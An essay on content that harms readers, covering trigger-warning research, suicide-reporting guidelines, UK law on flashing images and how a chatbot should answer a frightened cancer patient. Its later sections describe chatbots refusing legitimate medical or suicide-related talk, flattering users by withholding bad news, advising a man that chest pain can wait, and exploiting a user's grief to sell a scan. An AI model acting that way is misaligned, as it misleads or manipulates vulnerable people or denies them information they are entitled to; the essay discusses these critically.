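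A text that injures every reader therefore remains fictional, and success against image classifiers is weak evidence that an AI could write one. An AI could much more plausibly learn what a particular reader is vulnerable to. People often tell chatbots about their illnesses, fears and suicidal thoughts, and the woman who had seizures while reading *War and Peace* could have told one about them. A system that remembers such details would not need to search 10^400 texts to write something that could hurt that person.

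## Whether text that harms readers should be treated as a risk

A drug leaflet, a news story and a chatbot's answer can each hurt a few of the people who read them. The case for treating such text as a risk rests on three premises:

1. Some content injures some of its readers.
2. People can foresee the injury.
3. Restricting, labeling or rewording the content reduces the injury at an acceptable cost.

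Treating something as a risk means estimating how likely and how serious the harm is, then taking precautions in proportion. This rarely requires a ban. For example, peanuts can kill people who are allergic to them, but shops still sell them with a label. The argument also applies only to kinds of content for which its premises are true. They could all be true of flashing images but not of sad novels, so the argument can't justify a general rule against disturbing material.

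### Small effects on a few vulnerable people

Many of the injuries are minor, such as nocebo symptoms, which usually pass. News of a celebrity's suicide may lead to one or two additional deaths per million people. The serious injuries happen mostly to people who were already ill or in crisis. A critic could conclude that editors who wrote for their most fragile readers would leave everyone else less informed, for very little benefit.

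But the victims' vulnerability is a poor reason to ignore them. Shops put signs beside wet floors even though most customers would keep their balance. Some vulnerable people can't protect themselves because they don't know they are vulnerable, as the 1997 Pokémon broadcast showed. People also often come across dangerous material by accident. Orygen's *Over half of Australians exposed to self-harm and suicide-related content* (2025) reports that more than half of 3,549 people surveyed had seen such content on social media. Only 19 percent had searched for it.

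The critic is right that a large audience does not justify a precaution by itself, because the cost grows with the audience too. Suppose that each reader has a chance p of an injury of severity H, that a precaution prevents a share r of these injuries, and that it costs each reader c, for example in lost information. The precaution is worth taking if:

p × r × H > c.

The number of readers does not appear in this condition. When a newspaper leaves out how a celebrity died, p is tiny, but H is a death and c is close to zero because almost nobody needs that detail. A drug leaflet is a harder case. Suppose a vivid list of side effects makes 1 in 100 readers feel sick for an afternoon, and a vaguer list would prevent half of these cases. Among 10,000 readers, the vaguer list would spare 50 people an afternoon of nausea, but it would do more harm than good if it caused one reader to miss the signs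 of a fatal reaction.

### Predicting who will be hurt

People differ so much in what upsets them that nobody could list every dangerous topic in advance. *Trigger warnings in medical student education*, a literature review, notes this problem in classrooms, where teachers have proposed warnings for subjects as different as addiction, inequality and severe injuries. It also mentions the worry that students will ignore warnings if they see too many. In *Applying Trauma‐Informed Principles to Support Learner Engagement and Wellbeing*, a 2026 study of British medical teaching, one participant described students for whom "something bubbles up even when prepared and warned."

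Yet a rule can work without identifying the victims. About 1 person in 4,000 has photosensitive epilepsy. If 10,000 randomly chosen people see a dangerous flashing image, the chance that at least one of them has the condition is:

1 − (3,999/4,000)^10,000 ≈ 92 percent.

Whoever posts the image can be almost sure of reaching such a person without knowing who it is.

This kind of prediction requires a known link between some feature of the content and the injury. Such a link exists between flashing images and seizures, and probably between detailed descriptions of a suicide method and suicide attempts. But a street name or a brand of soap may bring back a trauma survivor's memories. The objection therefore applies to attempts to label everything that might distress someone, but not to narrow rules for content with a known effect.

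### When suppression draws attention

Attempts to hide information can make more people want it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a memoir by the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright. Bostrom calls it rather dull, but it became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Secrets are attractive in themselves, and someone who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable. The ban on discussing Roko's basilisk also made more people interested in the idea.

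Suppression is most likely to backfire when people notice it and can find the material elsewhere. If a chatbot announces that it can't discuss a topic, a curious user has a reason to look it up on a website that takes no precautions. An omission that nobody notices works better. Sonneck, Etzersdorfer and Nagel-Kuess's *Imitative suicide on the Viennese subway* (1994) reports that subway suicides in Vienna began to fall when newspapers agreed to stop reporting them. Readers then had no banned article to look for. However, readers can't object to an omission they don't know about, so quiet suppression is also easier to abuse.

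### The right to know and the misuse of the label

People have a strong claim to information about their own bodies and the dangers they face, even when it is painful. Bostrom thinks it is often best to do nothing about an information hazard, because ignorance can be more dangerous than knowledge. When the danger comes from knowing only part of the truth, he suggests supplying the rest. For example, a patient who has read that a drug causes dizziness may be less afraid after learning that the dizziness usually passes within a week.

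However, a right to know does not oblige anyone to listen. Bostrom points out that some people prefer not to know about a subject, and that on some accounts of well-being, telling them makes their lives worse. A woman who decides against a test for Huntington's disease may prefer not to know. The right also concerns facts more than presentation. A newspaper that reports a suicide without printing the farewell note informs the public almost as well as one that prints it.

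People can also use the word "infohazard" as an excuse to withhold information. Suppose a drug company asks a chatbot's developer to play down a drug's side effects, arguing that reading about them makes patients ill. The claim might well be true, but the company would profit even if it were false. Bostrom warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that people with access to secrets gain status and power from it, and so unsurprisingly consider publication dangerous.

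Such abuses are a reason to demand evidence before accepting the label. Anyone who wants to restrict a text should be able to explain what injury it causes and how often, and someone with nothing to gain from the restriction should check the answer. The drug company's request would fail if a calmer description could prevent the symptoms without hiding the side effects. Even people who oppose every restriction may rely on the idea of an information hazard. Bostrom suggests that perhaps the best reason for an absolute commitment to free inquiry is that convenient exceptions could weaken fragile norms of truthfulness. He counts that danger as an information hazard.

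### Trigger warnings

The evidence on trigger warnings, which tell people that material may bring back painful experiences, is discouraging, although labels seem like a good compromise because they leave the content available and let readers decide. Victoria Bridgland, Payton Jones and Benjamin Bellet combined 12 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (2023). In *The Illusion of 'Following the Science' in the War Over Trigger Warnings*, published by Heterodox Academy, the researchers say that the studies had more than 7,000 participants and that nearly all the results came from samples that included trauma survivors.

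Life in Mind's *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*, which summarizes a 2022 draft, reports that warnings raised people's anxiety before they saw the material by 0.43 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.09 to 0.77). If anxiety follows a bell curve, the average person who received a warning was more anxious than about two thirds of those who did not. The added anxiety would be worthwhile if it prepared people for the material, but warnings changed their distress afterward by only 0.02 standard deviations, which could easily be zero. The effect on avoidance was 0.06 and could also be zero. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Caution*, Bridgland concluded that the anxiety "doesn't seem to be any sort of helpful emotional preparation."

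Bridgland and two colleagues asked 261 people aged 17 to 25 to keep a diary for a week, because people might behave differently on their own phones than in an experiment. Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025) reports that nearly 90 percent of those who saw a warning chose to view the content anyway and gave curiosity as the reason. People with more symptoms of trauma, anxiety or depression were no more likely to avoid it. Flinders University's *Warning screens fail to deter Instagram users from seeing graphic content* (2023) describes a similar result for Instagram's screens over sensitive images.

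Trigger warnings remain popular. Sevincer, Tenbrueggen and Sokolis (2024), in *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, found that German students favored them but held beliefs about their effects that did not match the evidence. Warnings may still help some people in ways that average results don't show. In *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, a 2026 study, one person described scrolling past triggering posts to avoid a setback. But avoidance may not always be good, since the meta-analysis notes that avoiding reminders of a trauma can make post-traumatic stress disorder worse.

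The warnings may fail because they tell people to expect distress without telling them what to do about it. When researchers in one study asked people what came to mind on seeing a warning about their worst experience, most mentioned no helpful way of coping. A warning about flashing lights, by contrast, lets someone with photosensitive epilepsy look away. The research therefore does not discredit every warning, but it does suggest that a chatbot should not introduce a list of side effects with "this may upset you," which could itself bring on nocebo symptoms.

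### Guidelines for reporting suicide

Suicide reporting is where people have tried rewording on the largest scale. The World Health Organization and the International Association for Suicide Prevention publish guidelines for journalists, and the 2023 edition has 14 recommendations. These include leaving out the method, the location and the details of a suicide note, and adding where readers can find help and how people have coped with a crisis. Most such guidelines are voluntary, although some professional codes of journalism include them.

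*Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 studies from 11 countries that compared the periods before and after guidelines came out. Afterward, stories were 33 percent more likely to leave out the method. If 45 stories in 100 had left it out before, about 60 would do so afterward. Stories were also more likely to educate readers about suicide and less likely to blame it on a single cause. But journalists did not clearly become more careful about photographs, suicide notes or putting suicides at the top of the news.

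Only three of the studies counted deaths. Their combined estimate of the suicide rate after the guidelines was 97 percent of the earlier rate, with a confidence interval from 84 to 111 percent, so the guidelines may have prevented many deaths or none. The largest fall followed the Austrian guidelines, and it was clearest in regions where the media had worked closely with the guidelines' writers. Canada's guidelines were less successful, and some journalists there opposed them.

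These comparisons can't rule out the effects of other changes over the same years, and several of the researchers had worked on some of the studies they combined. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues report that journalists in several countries have argued that the evidence is too weak to justify changing how they work. Their objection is reasonable for the evidence on deaths, but following the guidelines requires them to give up so little that even a modest chance of saving a life justifies it. The same reasoning would not support refusing to report suicides at all, because that could hide a dangerous hospital ward or a failing prison.

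### The British offense of sending flashing images

The campaign for Britain's law against sending flashing images began when Zach, an eight-year-old boy with epilepsy, was raising money for the Epilepsy Society. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, people flooded the charity's profile with images meant to cause seizures. Zach was unharmed, but others with epilepsy reported having seizures.

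Since January 31, 2024, section 183 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* has made it a crime in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to send flashing images electronically, without a reasonable excuse, intending that viewing them will harm someone with epilepsy. Either the sender must believe that a person they know or suspect to have epilepsy might see the images, or it must be reasonably foreseeable that someone with epilepsy will be among the viewers. Harm includes alarm and distress as well as seizures, and the maximum sentence is five years in prison. The offense does not apply to health professionals doing their jobs, and an internet service that carries the message does not count as its sender.

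*The OSB and the Part 10 Comms Offences*, by the legal scholars Woods and Antoniou, explains that a proposed offense based on the harm a message might cause was dropped in November 2022 because of concerns about freedom of expression. The narrower offense of using flashing images as weapons succeeded politically. Flashing images were easier to regulate because doctors understand how they cause injury and banning their use as weapons doesn't suppress any opinion.

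Nobody has shown that the law prevents seizures. Prosecutors' figures reported by the Free Speech Union, a campaign group, show 292 people charged and 67 convicted under the Act's communications offenses. Most of the charges were for threatening messages, and there is no separate count for flashing images.

An American case raised the question of whether sending such an image can amount to assault. The Department of Justice alleged that the sender had told friends, "I hope this sends him into a seizure" (Fortune, 2017). The sender's lawyer warned of a slippery slope, asking how anyone can know whether a picture will set off a medical condition. The British law largely avoids this problem by requiring intent, but that requirement makes it a poor model for chatbots, which may hurt someone without intending anything. The law also covers only images.

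### The test from *Brandenburg v. Ohio*

American law protects most speech that might lead someone to violence. *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) concerned a Ku Klux Klan leader who said at a rally that if the government continued to suppress white people, "there might have to be some revengeance taken." Ohio convicted him under a 1919 law against advocating violence for political ends and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that a state may punish people for advocating force or lawbreaking only if their speech is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it.

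A chatbot's messages would rarely meet this test. In the warehouse case, no fire was imminent when the chatbot wrote most of its messages about the old quarrel. It is also unclear whether a system without intentions can direct its words to anything. The test concerns lawbreaking, so it does not cover text that makes a patient ill.

A common defense of the imminence requirement is that other people can answer a dangerous speaker when there is time. This argument works for a televised rally but is much weaker for a private conversation that nobody else can read. Justice William Douglas, who agreed with the result in *Brandenburg*, thought the government could punish speech only in rare cases where it was inseparable from action, as when someone falsely shouts "fire" in a crowded theater. Michelle Carter's phone call to Conrad Roy was closer to that shout than to the Klan leader's speech, because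 it came while Roy was deciding whether to live.

*Brandenburg* limits what governments may punish, so developers can still take many precautions with their own chatbots that a legislature could not impose on a newspaper. Courts have also not yet settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech.

### A chatbot that knows its reader

Journalists and broadcasters have to choose one version for everybody, whereas a chatbot writes for one person and may have information about that person's illnesses, fears and past crises. This weakens the objection that nobody can tell beforehand who will be hurt. A chatbot can leave out a detail only for readers who have been suicidal, which a newspaper can't do.

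Most of its alarms would still be false. Suppose that a million users ask about a disease, and that a blunt answer would seriously harm 1,000 of them. Using their histories, the chatbot flags 80 percent of these 1,000 people but also 5 percent of everyone else:

- Users it flags correctly: 0.80 × 1,000 = 800
- Users it flags by mistake: 0.05 × 999,000 = 49,950

Fewer than 2 percent of the flagged users are in danger. If the chatbot refused to answer them all, it would deny information to 62 people for each one it protected. If it only chose its words more carefully, its mistakes would do almost no harm. Better predictions of harm are therefore a good reason to adapt answers rather than withhold them.

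The same knowledge also makes people easier to exploit. If a chatbot knows that a user watched her mother die of cancer, it can avoid the subject or bring it up to sell her an unnecessary scan. European rules already prohibit some ways of exploiting vulnerable people. But a chatbot can also cause harm when it has nothing to sell. Models tend to agree more with users whose profiles they have, so one that knows a man is afraid of hospitals might assure him that his chest pain can wait.

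One way to tell care from exploitation is to ask whether the chatbot could openly explain what it did. It could easily tell a user that it left out the survival figures because they asked it to, but it could hardly tell them that it mentioned their mother because grief makes them more likely to buy.

A chatbot's refusal to discuss suicide can also be dangerous. Someone who writes about suicide in the middle of the night may have nobody else to tell, and the refusal may feel like another rejection. Studies of social media offer some indirect support. Participants in *Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* discussed the risk that censoring images of healed scars would increase stigma, and some knew of people whose posts about recovery had repeatedly disappeared. A chatbot filter that blocks every mention of suicide would likewise block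 users who are asking for help.

The guidelines for journalists suggest a better approach. A chatbot can withhold the details of a method but keep talking, tell the person where to find help, and describe how others have survived a crisis. However, it should keep talking without agreeing with the person, and encouraging them to harm themselves is still unsafe even if it also gives a hotline number.

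### Five answers to a frightened patient

Suppose that a woman opens a biopsy report on her phone on a Friday night, before her doctor has called. The report names a type of cancer, and she asks a chatbot whether she is going to die. Half of the people with this cancer live longer than 14 months, and 1 in 10 lives longer than five years. The chatbot could respond in at least five ways:

| Response | Message |
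|---|---|
| Refuse | "I can't discuss medical conditions. Please contact your doctor." |
| Warn | "The following information may be distressing. Median survival is 14 months." |
| Ask first | "I'm sorry. That's a hard thing to read on your own. Would you like to talk about survival now, or start with what this report can and can't tell you?" |
| Adapt the wording | "This is a serious cancer, and many people die of it. Half live longer than 14 months, and 1 in 10 lives longer than five years. Your doctor can tell you what your own results mean for those odds." |
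| Answer plainly | "Median survival is 14 months. Ten percent of patients survive for more than five years." |

The refusal would leave her with only a search engine until Monday. It might also frighten her more, since she could infer that the truth is too terrible to share, just as people inferred that a banned book must be worth reading. A refusal makes sense if the chatbot's medical answers are too unreliable, but then the chatbot should give that as the reason.

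The warning would add little, because she already knows that the subject is frightening. If she reacts like the participants in the trigger-warning studies, the warning will briefly make her more anxious, and she will find the number just as upsetting.

Some people, such as a patient who has to choose between treatments the next morning, would want the plain answer. But a patient can easily mistake a median survival of 14 months for a deadline, when half of patients live longer. The plain answer also assumes that the person asking wants statistics, and people who ask whether they are going to die sometimes want company instead.

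A question would help the chatbot find out which she wants. It would also let her wait to hear the rest until her sister arrives. But one question on a Friday night can't replace the counseling that people receive with a Huntington's test. Asking also has drawbacks, because an offer to postpone the survival figures implies that they are bad, and a series of questions would feel like evasion.

The adapted answer contains the same figures as the plain one but makes them harder to misread. Bostrom recommends choosing the format and context carefully for some information hazards, and this is a good example. A chatbot trained to please people may keep only the comforting half. If it mentioned only the patients who live longer than five years, she might delay treatment or put off planning for her children. She would also gain very little from the deception, because her doctor will probably call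 within days. Bostrom observes that when people are bound to hear bad news eventually, their disappointment is in a sense already certain.

The best response is to ask one short question and then answer truthfully, in as much detail as she wants. If she has told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts before, it should first ask whether she is safe and encourage her to call someone that night, and then still answer her question. If she replies that she just wants the numbers, it should give them to her.
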